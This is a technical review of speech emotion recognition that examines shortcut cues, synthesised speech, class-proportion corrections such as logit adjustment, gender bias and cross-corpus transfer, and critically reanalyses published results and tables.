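For depression, two of the three silence scores are no better than the baseline of always choosing the larger class. The third is 0.08 higher, but a fifth of the participants is only 55 people, so a few of them could account for the difference. There is therefore little evidence of a cue in the silence in this corpus. One of the full-recording scores is also no better than the baseline, so a similar score from silence is not evidence of what the model learned.

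The dysarthria scores are far above the estimated baseline, but a fifth of TORGO's 15 speakers is only three people, and the baseline would be higher if most of the test recordings came from healthy speakers. Schu and colleagues tested every speaker, so their results are more convincing. Their results also cast doubt on the wav2vec 2.0 score of 0.90, since similar features did little better than chance in their experiment.

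Jouaiti and Ma do not claim that recording conditions explain all of the performance, because a gap in speech may contain the patient's breathing as well as room noise. They did find direct evidence that room or equipment noise can be informative. On a corpus of speech from people who stutter, silence alone predicted the recording site with a weighted F1 of up to 0.89.

### Changing the microphone or room in emotional speech

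SER has few tests like these, and no silence-only or noise-only test on a major emotion corpus appears to have been published. Such a test would need some care because pauses can convey emotion. *The Effect of Silence Feature in Dimensional Speech Emotion Recognition* (2020) notes that a happy speaker may pause less than a sad one. Researchers could extract the same length of silence from every clip so that a classifier could not use the amount of pausing.

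More tests change the recording conditions but keep the speech the same. In *Mic2Mic*, Mathur, Isopoussu and colleagues (2020) played RAVDESS through a loudspeaker in a quiet room and recorded it simultaneously with six microphones of three types. Accuracy fell by 4% to 9% when they trained an emotion classifier on one type of microphone and tested it on another. Every training clip came from the same type of microphone, so this loss reflects ordinary domain shift rather than a shortcut.

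Derington and colleagues included similar tests in their suite. They took 5,000 clips that a headset, a boundary microphone and a phone had recorded at the same time, and checked whether the models gave the same predictions for each version. They also simulated different rooms and microphone positions. audEERING, the company where most of the team worked, published detailed figures for the simulations in *Robustness simulated recording condition*. For arousal, on a scale from 0 to 1, an average of 87% of predictions stayed within 0.05 of their original value when the microphone moved, but only 63% did when the room changed. For valence, the figures were 62% and 65%, respectively.

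The models passed between 26% and 69% of all the robustness tests. The most robust was a wav2vec 2.0 model whose pretraining data included telephone speech. Adding coughs or sneezes made models predict happiness more often, perhaps because they treated the sounds as laughter.

These results show that predictions depend on recording conditions, but not that the models learned to associate particular conditions with particular emotions.

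### Emotion recognition on synthesised speech

Replacing the human speaker with a speech synthesiser is a larger change. In March 2026, Ge, Zhao and colleagues tested emotion2vec, a self-supervised model built for emotion recognition, in *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech*. Synthesiser developers use such models to check whether their systems express the right emotion, which assumes that the models work on synthetic voices.

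Emotion2vec did badly on synthesised speech from the start, and the team tried to rule out simple explanations. It still did badly after four annotators removed clips that did not clearly express the target emotion. A lack of training examples for rarer emotions could not fully explain the problem, because the model also did badly on common ones such as anger and happiness. To rule out unfamiliar wording, the team transcribed human recordings and synthesised speech from the transcripts.

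They then fine-tuned one version of emotion2vec on human speech and another on synthesised speech. The table gives accuracy in per cent. There are no results for synthesised RAVDESS because the team used all of those clips for training.

| Training speech | Human IEMOCAP | Human RAVDESS | Human TESS | Synthesised IEMOCAP | Synthesised TESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 71.3 | 77.9 | 99.6 | 49.6 | 15.3 |
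| Synthesised | 55.7 | 22.1 | 15.0 | 89.2 | 91.8 |

Each version did well on the kind of speech it was trained on and much worse on the other. On synthesised speech, the human-trained version scored slightly lower than it would have by always answering "neutral". Judging by the scores for individual emotions, 185 of the 361 synthesised IEMOCAP test clips and 37 of the 196 synthesised TESS clips were neutral, so always giving that answer would have scored 51% and 19%.

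The near-perfect TESS score probably overstates how well the model recognises emotion in human speech. The model classified 279 of 280 clips correctly (40 clips per emotion). These clips are a small sample of a corpus with only two speakers, so the model had almost certainly trained on the same voices. Switching to synthesised speech therefore changed the speakers as well.

Ge and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that the gap persists in stronger recognisers. With synthesised speech, the score of C2SER, another SER model, fell from 78.6% to 74.2% on IEMOCAP but rose from 47.5% to 54.6% on TESS. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on both, from 65.1% to 72.0% on IEMOCAP and from 22.1% to 26.5% on TESS. Synthetic speech doesn't explain the models' low scores on TESS, since both scored even lower on the original recordings.

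Accuracy also varies with the synthesiser. On TESS sentences, emotion2vec was 46% accurate with speech from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini TTS and 64% accurate with speech from OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio. On CREMA-D sentences, the accuracies were 33% and 53%, respectively.

The team also tested two audio language models, Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o Audio. The models averaged 73.3% on two datasets where the words usually reveal the emotion, but only 19.6% on TESS and CREMA-D, where the words do not. Telling the models to ignore the words made no difference. These results agree with those of the LISTEN benchmark, although the datasets differ in more than their wording.

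### What the features contain

Ge and colleagues investigated why emotion2vec failed by training linear probes on its frozen features, using clips balanced across emotions and synthesisers. The probes' balanced accuracy (the same measure as UAR) was 99.8% for distinguishing human from synthesised speech, 96.3% for identifying the vocoder (the component that produces the final waveform), 75.0% for identifying the synthesis model, and 59.9% for identifying the emotion.

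Chance accuracy is 50% for telling human from synthetic speech and 14% for choosing among seven emotions, so these percentages are not directly comparable. The emotion probe scored well above chance.

The probes can't show whether the emotion classifier uses any of this information, but another of the team's experiments suggests that it hardly uses the sound of the vocoder. The synthesiser CosyVoice 2 works in three stages. A language model turns text into speech tokens, which are codes for successive short pieces of speech. A second model turns the tokens into a spectrogram, and a vocoder turns the spectrogram into sound. Ge and colleagues passed TESS recordings through different parts of this process:

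| Input to emotion2vec | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original human recording | 83.9% |
| Human spectrogram, vocoder | 82.4% |
| Tokens from human speech, then the last two stages | 84.1% |
| Tokens predicted from text, then the last two stages | 34.6% |

In the last two rows, the original recording served as a reference for the voice. The features may reveal the vocoder almost perfectly, but passing human speech through it caused a drop of only 1.5 points. Nearly all of the total drop came from predicting the tokens from text.

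### Shortcuts or unfamiliar input?

Ge and colleagues conclude that SER models "often exploit non-robust shortcuts". The results don't establish this for the model trained only on human speech. Every training clip was human, so whether a clip was synthetic could not have predicted its emotion. The model may have relied on another incidental property of the human recordings that is missing from synthesised speech, but they do not identify one.

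Alternatively, the model may have failed because the synthesiser delivered sentences in an unfamiliar way. The experiment with CosyVoice 2 rules out artificial sound alone as the cause, since it caused almost no trouble when the tokens came from a human recording. But a model trained on two actresses might well miss an expression of anger that differs from anything in its training data, even if a person can recognise it, without having used a shortcut.

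Some of the synthesised clips may also have expressed the emotion poorly. Removing unclear clips raised the accuracy on text-driven speech from 35% to about 50%. The annotators, graduate students from the research group, knew the target emotion and only had to say whether the clip expressed it. They might have agreed with the target less often if they had chosen from seven emotions, as listeners usually do. But Ge and colleagues found no strong relationship between how often a synthesiser's clips passed this check and how well emotion2vec recognised them, so unclear emotion is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

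A later experiment gives better evidence for a shortcut. The team trained a small classifier on frozen emotion2vec features from both human and synthesised speech. CosyVoice 2 and Kimi-Audio generated the synthesised clips using text from IEMOCAP and TESS. The classifier averaged 73% on human speech and 89% on new synthesised clips of the same kind.

They then tested it on synthesised CREMA-D sentences. The training data included human recordings from CREMA-D but none of the synthesised ones. They also trained adversarial versions, using gradient reversal to hide whether a clip was synthetic, which vocoder produced it, or which synthesis model did. They fine-tuned an audio language model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, on the same mixture. The table gives percentage accuracy on CREMA-D.

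| Model | Human speech | Synthesisers in training | New synthesisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 78.4 | 32.8 | 49.4 |
| Adversarial, hiding human or synthetic | 72.1 | 47.3 | 50.2 |
| Adversarial, hiding the vocoder | 71.7 | 51.4 | 46.9 |
| Adversarial, hiding the synthesis model | 72.0 | 41.2 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 82.2 | 68.9 | 57.1 |

Ge and colleagues conclude that adversarial training did not help the model generalise. That conclusion is fair for new synthesisers, but adversarial training raised accuracy by 8 to 19 points on the two synthesisers in the training data. Three more versions with balanced training batches also improved, by 10 to 14 points.

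The ordinary classifier did worse with the synthesisers it had trained on than with new ones. A corpus cue could explain this, while unfamiliar sound does not easily explain it. About half of the synthesised IEMOCAP test clips were neutral, compared with about a third of the human ones. If the training clips had similar proportions, the classifier could have learned to associate the two synthesisers with neutral speech. It would then have made more mistakes when the same synthesisers spoke CREMA-D sentences in other emotions. Hiding the source of the clips would have reduced those mistakes.

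However, the two synthesised test sets contain different clips, and the new synthesisers include OpenAI's, whose speech was easier for emotion2vec in the earlier tests. Adversarial training may also have helped for some other reason. A direct check could balance the emotions within each synthesiser's training clips, as with corpora A and B, to see whether the ordinary classifier improves.

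## Class proportions and what balancing them corrects

Suppose that 80% of the clips in a corpus are neutral and 20% are angry. A model that always answers "neutral" then has an accuracy of 80% but a UAR of only 50%. Trained models rarely do this, but they tend to favor "neutral" on ambiguous clips. If a clip sounds equally like neutral and angry speech, "neutral" is still the better guess in this corpus, because it will be right four times out of five.

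The class prior (the proportion of each label) is an unusual cue because no single recording contains it. A model learns it during training, and it shifts the model's predictions toward the more common labels when a recording is ambiguous. This raises overall accuracy on a test set with the same proportions. But if the training clips were mostly neutral, the model will label too many angry clips neutral in a corpus where half the clips are angry.

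### Replacing the training mix with the target mix

Bayes' rule gives an exact correction, on one assumption. For an emotion e and a recording x, the probability that a model should learn from its training data is:

P_train(e | x) = P_train(x | e) × P_train(e) / P_train(x)

The same rule holds in the target data, where the model will be used. Now assume that each emotion sounds the same in both datasets, so that P_train(x | e) = P_target(x | e). Dividing one equation by the other gives:

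P_target(e | x) = P_train(e | x) × [P_target(e) / P_train(e)] × [P_train(x) / P_target(x)]

The last factor is the same for every emotion, so we can drop it. This leaves the model's original probability for each emotion, multiplied by that emotion's target proportion and divided by its training proportion. We then rescale the results to add up to 1.

Take a model trained on the 80 to 20 mix that gives a clip a probability of 0.70 for neutral and 0.30 for angry. If the target data is half neutral and half angry, the correction goes as follows:

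- Neutral: 0.70 × 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.4375
- Angry: 0.30 × 0.50 / 0.20 = 0.75
- Neutral after rescaling: 0.4375 / (0.4375 + 0.75) = 0.37

The decision changes to angry. The clip sounded more like anger than neutral, since a clip with no evidence either way would have scored 0.80 for neutral.

A network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Multiplying a class's probability by a ratio amounts to adding the logarithm of that ratio to its logit, so the method is called logit adjustment. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) explains that for a balanced target, subtracting the logarithm of each class's training proportion from its logit is enough.

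Resampling and weighting correct for class proportions during training instead. With 8,000 neutral and 2,000 angry clips, a researcher can resample by dropping 6,000 neutral clips or using every angry clip four times. Dropping clips loses varied examples, while repeating clips makes them easier for the model to memorise. *Explainable speech emotion recognition through attentive pooling* (2025) describes a compromise on podcast speech that cut the largest imbalance between classes from 26:1 to 8:1.

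A weighted loss keeps all the clips but counts mistakes on rare classes more heavily. A common weight for each class is N / (C × N_c), where N is the total number of clips, C is the number of classes, and N_c is the number of clips in that class. Here the weights are 0.625 for neutral and 2.5 for angry. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training with these weights would turn the 0.70 above into the same 0.37, because it multiplies the two probabilities by 0.625 and 2.5 before rescaling them to sum to 1.

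Real data is limited, so the methods give different results. A weighted model can overfit the few rare clips that receive large weights. Logit adjustment needs no retraining, but it assumes the model's probabilities are accurate. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that the prior a model has learned can differ from the class counts, and recommends estimating that prior from the model's predictions.

### When nobody knows the target mix

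The best policy for a high UAR is to adjust to equal class proportions, whatever the proportions in the target data. Accuracy depends on the target proportions. Macro-F1 does too, because a class's precision falls when the class becomes rarer.

Sometimes the organisers of a test announce its class proportions. Otherwise, a developer can label a random sample of the target recordings and estimate them from the counts. *Feature-Balanced Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2023) mentions a method that adjusts logits to the label frequencies of any test set, but someone still has to supply them.

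One can also estimate the class proportions from unlabelled recordings. Suppose that, on held-out clips from the training corpus, the model labels 90% of neutral clips and 40% of angry ones as neutral. On the target recordings, it labels 60% of clips as neutral. If q is the true neutral share of the target recordings, then 0.9q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.6, so q is 0.4, whereas counting the model's labels would give 0.6.

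This estimate relies on the same assumption as the correction itself, that each emotion sounds the same in both datasets. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) examines logit adjustment without that assumption, in which case the formula needs a further factor for each class, P_target(x | e) / P_train(x | e), which is rarely available. The assumption is doubtful when one dataset is acted and the other spontaneous. A model that has learned anger from shouting actors will give a quietly angry podcast guest too low a probability of anger, and adjusting the class proportions will not correct that error.

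### The MSP-Podcast challenges of 2024 and 2025

Two open contests on podcast speech nearly meet the assumption, because their training and test clips come from one corpus but have different class proportions. Goncalves, Salman and colleagues (2024) organised the first and describe it in *Odyssey 2024*. Nearly half of its usable training clips were neutral and about 2% were fearful, while its test set contained the eight emotions in equal numbers. Entrants knew the test set was balanced.

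Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared training with and without class weights in *1st Place Solution to Odyssey Emotion Recognition Challenge Task1*. They used two losses, ordinary cross-entropy and focal loss, which reduces the penalty on clips the model already classifies correctly with confidence. The scores below, in per cent, are for the development set, where 37% of the clips are neutral.

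| Loss | Class weights | UAR | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | equal | 32.6 | 32.8 | 51.1 |
| Cross-entropy | inverse to frequency | 36.0 | 33.8 | 44.0 |
| Focal | equal | 32.9 | 33.3 | 51.9 |
| Focal | inverse to frequency | 35.6 | 34.2 | 45.7 |

Weighting raised UAR by about three points and macro-F1 by about one, but lowered accuracy by six or seven points because the model classified fewer clips from the frequent classes correctly. On a balanced test set, accuracy equals UAR, so this drop disappears. In a call centre where most callers sound neutral, the weighted model would probably be wrong more often than the unweighted one.

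The winning system combined seven such models. Its accuracy fell from 49.3% on the development set to 37.3% on the test set, but nearly all of this 12-point drop came from the change in class proportions. Its UAR on the development set was already 36.6%, so its average recognition across emotions was about the same on both sets.

The 2025 contest attracted 93 teams, according to Reddy Naini and colleagues. Its test set was again balanced, with 400 clips per emotion, but in the training set neutral clips outnumbered fearful ones by 26 to 1. The entrants' comparisons suggest that balancing beyond a weighted loss adds little.

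*MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system. The team first trained each component on all the data with mild class weights, then continued on random subsets with the same number of clips from each class. Leaving out the second stage lowered the average macro-F1 of four components from 0.421 to 0.416 on a balanced internal test, but slightly raised accuracy. Replacing the raters' full votes with a single label per clip lowered macro-F1 more, to 0.389.

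Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, whose single system beat most submissions, tried to improve recognition of rare emotions with augmentation. They joined or overlapped clips from frequent and rare classes and averaged their labels. They also randomly dropped some raters' votes for the frequent emotions. On the unbalanced development set, macro-F1 rose from 0.401 to 0.406, average precision on the rare emotions rose from 0.301 to 0.328, and accuracy fell from 53.8% to 53.5%. Every run used the same random seed, so the change in macro-F1 could easily be noise.

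This kind of mixing could create a new cue, because every mixed clip includes a rare emotion, so an audible join between two recordings predicts a rare label during training. An entry to the 2024 contest, *Adapting WavLM for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2024), reports no significant improvement from adding altered copies of clips from the rarer classes.

The best loss may also depend on the model. *ABHINAYA* (Dutta, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) compared three losses on a balanced validation set. All three included class weights, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of weighting. One loss, vector scaling, also adjusts the logits using the logarithm of each class's training proportion. Replacing weighted focal loss with vector scaling lowered macro-F1 from 37.7% to 33.2% for the paper's best speech model but raised it from 30.1% to 33.7% for a fine-tuned text model.

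Dutta and colleagues suspect that vector scaling works better when a model already separates the emotions fairly well before fine-tuning, as their text model did. Combining vector scaling with class weights may also correct for class proportions twice. A model trained this way on both speech and text had an F1 of 29% on fear, the rarest class, but only 16% on neutral, the most common. Their best speech model, trained with focal loss, had 17% on fear and 37% on neutral. The two models also differ in size and input, so this is only weak evidence of overcorrection.

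Knowing the target mix did not make the task easy. The winner's macro-F1 on the 2025 test set was 0.432. Dutta and colleagues later reached 0.440 by finishing the training of one component, and *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) lists that score as the state of the art. Some errors do not seem to come from a bias towards frequent classes. In 2024, the winning system often mistook fear, contempt and disgust for anger, although angry clips made up only 6% of its training data. Goncalves and colleagues suggest that these emotions sound too much alike for the models to separate.

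### Balanced labels that still depend on gender

Even when the classes are equal in size, the emotion label can correlate with another attribute of the clips. It can depend on the corpus, or on the speaker's gender if, for instance, men supply most of the angry clips and women most of the neutral ones. Balancing the emotions within each corpus or gender corrects this.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Emo-bias*, looked for this effect in 96 models trained on six corpora. For each model, they checked whether each gender had the higher F1 on the emotions that were more common in its clips than in the other gender's. The correlations ranged from 0.35 to 1.00 on four acted corpora and from 0.22 to 0.62 on two podcast corpora.

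Part of that correlation may come from F1 itself. Suppose a model finds 60% of happy clips and wrongly calls 20% of other clips happy, for men and women alike. If half of the women's test clips are happy, its F1 for women is 0.67. If only a fifth of the men's test clips are happy, its F1 for men is 0.50. This difference comes entirely from the proportion of happy clips in each test group.

In *EMO-Debias*, Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by changing the gender mix only in the training and development data. They used MSP-Podcast and CREMA-D, and varied the gender ratio within each emotion from 1:1 to 1:40. In the podcast data, men were the majority for anger, disgust, happiness and neutral, and women for the other four emotions. At 1:20, for example, the training set had 3,357 angry clips by men and 167 by women, but 102 sad clips by men and 2,051 by women. They trained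 a small classifier on frozen WavLM features to predict the distribution of raters' votes across the emotions, using a loss that already balanced the emotion classes.

As the ratio went from 1:1 to 1:40, the typical difference in recall between men and women grew from 0.08 to 0.21 on MSP-Podcast and from 0.10 to 0.31 on CREMA-D. Macro-F1 changed little, from 0.41 to 0.42 on MSP-Podcast and from 0.68 to 0.64 on CREMA-D.

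So the models' performance on each gender depends on the training mix, even with a class-balanced loss. It is less clear that they use gender as a cue, because a model trained on only 167 angry women may also miss women's anger for lack of examples.

Lin and colleagues then compared 13 debiasing methods at a ratio of 1:20. The table shows a selection, again with WavLM features.

| Method | MSP-Podcast, macro-F1 | MSP-Podcast, recall gap | CREMA-D, macro-F1 | CREMA-D, recall gap |
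|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Giving the rarer gender more weight | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Dropping clips to equalise gender within each emotion | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Minimising the loss of the worse-off gender, adjusted for group size | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Pulling features of the same emotion together, without gender labels | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
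| Adversarial training against gender | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They call reweighting the most effective method that uses gender labels, with a macro-F1 comparable to the baseline. That is true on CREMA-D, but on MSP-Podcast reweighting lowered macro-F1 by six points, and dropping clips lowered it by eight. The methods that barely lowered macro-F1 there left most of the recall gap in place.

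Adversarial training made the two genders receive each emotion label about equally often, but it greatly widened the gap in recall between them. Lin and colleagues suggest that removing gender information disturbed the relationships between emotions that occur together. However, the figures are hard to reconcile and need checking before anyone draws conclusions from them. On CREMA-D, the difference in F1 between the genders was 0.66 while overall macro-F1 was 0.64, so one gender would need nearly perfect scores.

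A correction made on one corpus may also work less well on another. In *Is It Still Fair?*, Upadhyay, Chien and Lee (2025) trained models on MSP-Podcast, adapted them to a Mandarin podcast corpus, and measured how differently they treated men and women. For anger, reweighting reduced the gap in how often each gender received the label from 0.380 to 0.159 on the English test set. The gap fell from 0.534 to 0.321 on the Mandarin test set, leaving it twice as large as the English gap. A second measure, which compares the two genders' rates of correct and false detections, fell by more than half in English but only from 0.459 to 0.416 in Mandarin.

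### Matching two corpora

Balancing can also help explain why one training corpus works better than another. Wongpithayadisai, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025) recorded 200 Thai actors in scripted and improvised sessions for *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus*. They trained one version of a small network on THAI-SER and another on IEMOCAP, using four emotions, and tested both on two other corpora, the German Emo-DB and the Italian EMOVO.

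The version trained on THAI-SER did better on both, but THAI-SER has more speakers and hours. The team therefore selected the Thai sessions closest to IEMOCAP's in gender, emotion mix and the balance of scripted and improvised speech, and cut both corpora to about two and a half hours. The table gives UAR in per cent, with chance at 25%.

| Training corpus | Emo-DB, full | Emo-DB, matched | EMOVO, full | EMOVO, matched |
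|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 36.6 | 35.8 | 33.8 | 33.6 |
| THAI-SER | 52.0 | 50.4 | 43.1 | 42.4 |

Matching hardly changed the difference, which fell from 15 points to just under 15 on Emo-DB and stayed at about 9 on EMOVO. The matched properties therefore explain very little of THAI-SER's advantage.

Several unmatched properties could explain it. The Thai raters heard the voice without seeing the actor's face, whereas IEMOCAP's raters watched video, so the Thai labels may fit the audio better. The team also kept only the THAI-SER clips on which raters largely agreed, about half of the corpus, and these may resemble Emo-DB's clear, prototypical expressions of emotion. In the scripted sessions, the Thai actors spoke the same sentences in every emotion, so the network could learn less from the words. The matched comparison cannot separate these explanations.

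Balancing the classes in a single corpus has the same limit, because it does not show which features a model uses. Logit adjustment adds a fixed amount to each class's score on every clip, so a model that recognises anger by a low microphone gain will still do so. Resampling and weighting may change what a model learns, but equal class counts do not favour pitch over gain. In the audit by Baah-Mensah and Owusu, every model did worse on new speakers in RAVDESS, even though that corpus has nearly equal classes. Researchers can also only balance properties that someone has recorded, which usually include the speaker's gender but seldom the gain.

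## What a drop on unfamiliar test sets does and does not show

To catch cues that nobody has recorded, researchers test a model on a corpus that played no part in its training. A low microphone gain may accompany anger in one studio and mean nothing in another, so a model that depends on it should do worse in the second. The argument from a low score to a shortcut usually has this form:

1. The model scores well on held-out clips from its own corpus.
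2. It scores badly on another corpus.
3. The labels mean the same in both corpora, and people express the emotions in the same way.
4. Nothing else about the second corpus makes the task harder.
5. So the model relied on shortcuts in its own corpus.

Researchers can measure the first two premises. They usually assume the third and fourth, which are often false. Measuring the first also requires care, because speaker overlap or duplicated clips can raise the home score and so enlarge the drop.

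### Emotions and labels that change with the corpus

People may voice the same emotion differently in a studio and in a conversation, so one label can cover two ways of speaking. *Distilled HuBERT for Mobile Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) reports a possible example. With 4,900 acted CREMA-D clips added to the IEMOCAP training data, accuracy on IEMOCAP rose by 1.2 points and macro-F1 by 1.4, but recall for sadness fell by 2.9, with more sad clips mistaken for neutral ones. The paper attributes this drop to the theatrical sadness of the CREMA-D actors, though all these changes are small enough to be chance.

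When a model trained on acted speech is tested on natural speech, the definition of a correct answer usually changes along with the style of speech. Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *VoxEmo*, catalogued 35 corpora in 15 languages. All seven natural corpora use listeners' judgements as labels, while 24 of the 28 acted ones record only the emotion the actor intended. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) makes the same point about Emozionalmente, an Italian acted corpus. Models trained on its intended labels had transferred poorly to other corpora, but this cannot show that the labels were the cause, because the speakers, acoustics, class sizes and annotation all changed too.

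Researchers also have to reconcile the datasets' emotion labels. A classifier trained on the usual four IEMOCAP emotions cannot predict disgust, fear or surprise. On the seven emotions of MELD, its recall for those three is zero, so its UAR cannot exceed 4/7, or 57%. *Plug-and-Play Emotion Graphs for Compositional Prompting in Zero-Shot Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) follows earlier work in dropping disgust and fear from MELD, which makes the test easier and its scores hard to compare with results on all seven emotions.

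Even with identical lists, the proportions differ. From the class counts in *Prompt Amplification and Zero-Shot Late Fusion in Audio-Language Models* (2026), one can work out the mix of the four emotions that most cross-corpus tests use:

| Corpus | Neutral | Sad |
|---|---|---|
| MSP-Podcast | 52% | 8% |
| IEMOCAP | 31% | 20% |
| RAVDESS | 14% | 29% |

A model that learned its prior from podcasts will call too many RAVDESS clips neutral, which logit adjustment can partly correct.

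A model may also score lower on an unfamiliar test set because the recordings are harder to hear. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues mixed street and other city noise into the MSP-Podcast test clips at the same level as the speech. The UAR of their best model fell from 0.609 to 0.546, although the speakers, words and labels stayed the same.

### SER Evals: from 0.78 to 0.19

In *SER Evals*, Osman, Kaplan and Nadeem (2024) report one of the largest drops in the literature. They assembled 19 corpora in 13 languages, mostly less familiar ones, and mapped their labels onto eight shared classes. They froze nine pretrained encoders and trained a small network of about 500,000 parameters on top of each. The network classified every frame of a recording, and the average of its outputs gave the predicted emotion.

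Each encoder has a matrix of scores, with training corpora as rows and test corpora as columns. The diagonal holds the in-domain scores, from a model trained on 80% of a corpus and tested on the other 20%. The other cells hold the out-of-domain scores. Only nine corpora with supposedly matching labels count towards the out-of-domain results, and logit adjustment compensates for their different class proportions. The table gives the average macro-F1 for seven of the encoders.

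| Encoder | In-domain (19 corpora) | Out-of-domain (9 corpora) |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 0.782 | 0.194 |
| Whisper large | 0.781 | 0.198 |
| WavLM large | 0.765 | 0.161 |
| CLAP, pretrained on music and speech | 0.743 | 0.148 |
| HuBERT large | 0.733 | 0.157 |
| MERT, pretrained on music | 0.708 | 0.127 |
| w2v-BERT 2.0 | 0.668 | 0.142 |

Random guessing among seven equally common emotions gives a macro-F1 of about 0.14, so several of these models transferred hardly anything.

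The two columns describe different tasks, though. The in-domain average includes ten corpora missing from the out-of-domain average, and nine of those ten have only four to six classes. Eight of the nine corpora in the out-of-domain average have seven or eight classes. This difference probably explains part of the fall from 0.78 to 0.19, but Osman and colleagues do not report an in-domain average for just the nine corpora in the out-of-domain average.

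The training and test corpora usually differ in language too. Of the nine corpora, three are in English, two in Italian, and one each in Spanish, Turkish, French and Bangla, so only 8 of the 72 possible pairs of a training corpus and a different test corpus share a language. The benchmark therefore mostly measures transfer between languages, and Whisper's lead may come partly from its training on transcribed speech in many languages. Multilingual pretraining alone was evidently not enough, since w2v-BERT 2.0 also had it.

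The nine corpora also do not all share the same labels. Osman and colleagues describe their classes as exactly the same apart from "other", which would allow the class counts to differ by at most one, but the counts range from six to eight. MESD, the six-class corpus, consists of single words in Mexican Spanish and has no surprise label.

Osman and colleagues name URDU and AESDD, a Greek corpus, among the easiest corpora for models trained elsewhere. Their table marks both as ineligible for out-of-domain testing, so this comparison apparently includes cells that the averages exclude.

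The in-domain scores may also be too high. Osman and colleagues do not mention separating speakers in the 80/20 split, and one of the 19 corpora has a single speaker, whose voice must appear in both parts. A music encoder reached 0.71, which suggests that many of the in-domain tests were easy.

The models may still have relied on shortcuts, and they clearly did not learn rules that carry over to unfamiliar test sets. But the size of the drop cannot measure how much they relied on shortcuts.

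### Keeping the test clips the same

The drop is usually measured as S(A, A) − S(A, B), where S(A, B) is the score of a model trained on corpus A and tested on corpus B. This mixes the model's failure to transfer with any difference in difficulty between the two corpora. A fairer comparison is S(B, B) − S(A, B), which changes the training corpus but keeps the test clips and labels the same.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio, an audio language model, on one of four English corpora at a time, updating under 0.15% of its parameters. They tested each fine-tuned version on all four corpora. The figures are macro-F1 in per cent, with the number of emotions in each corpus in brackets.

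| Fine-tuned on | CREMA-D (6) | IEMOCAP (4) | MELD (7) | MSP-Podcast (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 91.1 | 79.9 | 30.7 | 25.8 |
| IEMOCAP | 76.8 | 82.4 | 24.7 | 31.5 |
| MELD | 86.6 | 81.6 | 39.3 | 34.1 |
| MSP-Podcast | 78.6 | 68.1 | 30.8 | 29.2 |

The IEMOCAP model scores 82.4 on IEMOCAP and 24.7 on MELD. This drop of nearly 58 points is weaker evidence of shortcuts than it looks, because even the model fine-tuned on MELD scores only 39.3 there. The IEMOCAP model trails it by about 15 points, and was not trained on three of the seven emotions. On podcasts, the IEMOCAP model beats the model fine-tuned on podcasts. The MELD model scores more than twice as high on IEMOCAP as on MELD, and comes within a point of the model fine-tuned on IEMOCAP.

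Zhang and colleagues also tested a second model, Audio Flamingo 3, which improved after fine-tuning on a different corpus in only 3 of 12 cases. It also got worse on MELD and MSP-Podcast after fine-tuning on those same corpora, which suggests that the training settings were a poor fit for it. Its failures on corpora it was not fine-tuned on are therefore weak evidence about transfer.

Halmai and Gosztolya (2026), in *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, came closer to changing only the language. They used the English corpus MSP-Podcast and the Taiwanese Mandarin corpus BIIC-Podcast, whose makers followed MSP-Podcast's annotation protocol. They fine-tuned one WavLM model on about 100 hours of each corpus. On the Mandarin development set, the English model's scores were mostly 0.05 to 0.1 lower than the Mandarin model's.

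On the Mandarin test set, the Mandarin model had a concordance correlation of 0.554 for arousal but only 0.271 for valence and 0.087 for dominance. Suppose a researcher tested only an English model and saw its valence score fall from 0.6 on English test data to 0.2 on this test set. The researcher might well blame the model's reliance on English words, without knowing that a model trained on 100 hours of Mandarin scored little better.

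Halmai and Gosztolya also fine-tuned the English model on small amounts of Mandarin. Two hours were enough to match the Mandarin model on arousal, but matching it on valence took 20 hours. This fits the evidence that models infer valence partly from words, but Mandarin speakers may also express valence differently. The corpora also differ, since BIIC-Podcast has fewer raters per clip and includes material other than podcasts.

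Even when two models are compared on the same clips, the one trained on the target corpus may score higher partly because it has learned that corpus's shortcuts. The gap between them would then reflect those shortcuts as well as anything the other model failed to learn.

### Do models that score better at home transfer better?

Comparing the drops of two models can be more informative than looking at one model's drop. If both are trained on the same corpus and tested on the same unfamiliar set, the change in language, labels and class mix is the same for both, so any difference between their drops must come from the models or how they were built.

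Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues provide many such pairs. They trained their 43 audio models on four MSP-Podcast emotions and tested them on the same emotions in Emo-DB and IEMOCAP. Here are the UARs of eight models, where chance is 0.25. The models in the last four rows use expert-designed features, either summarised over the clip or kept as a sequence of frames.

| Model | MSP-Podcast | Emo-DB | IEMOCAP |
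|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large, previously trained on podcast ratings | 0.609 | 0.806 | 0.617 |
| HuBERT large | 0.570 | 0.756 | 0.544 |
| EfficientNet, pretrained on images | 0.537 | 0.590 | 0.406 |
| CNN14 | 0.524 | 0.715 | 0.429 |
| 2013 challenge features, summary | 0.503 | 0.627 | 0.495 |
| 2013 challenge features, sequence | 0.505 | 0.489 | 0.365 |
| eGeMAPS, summary | 0.479 | 0.530 | 0.491 |
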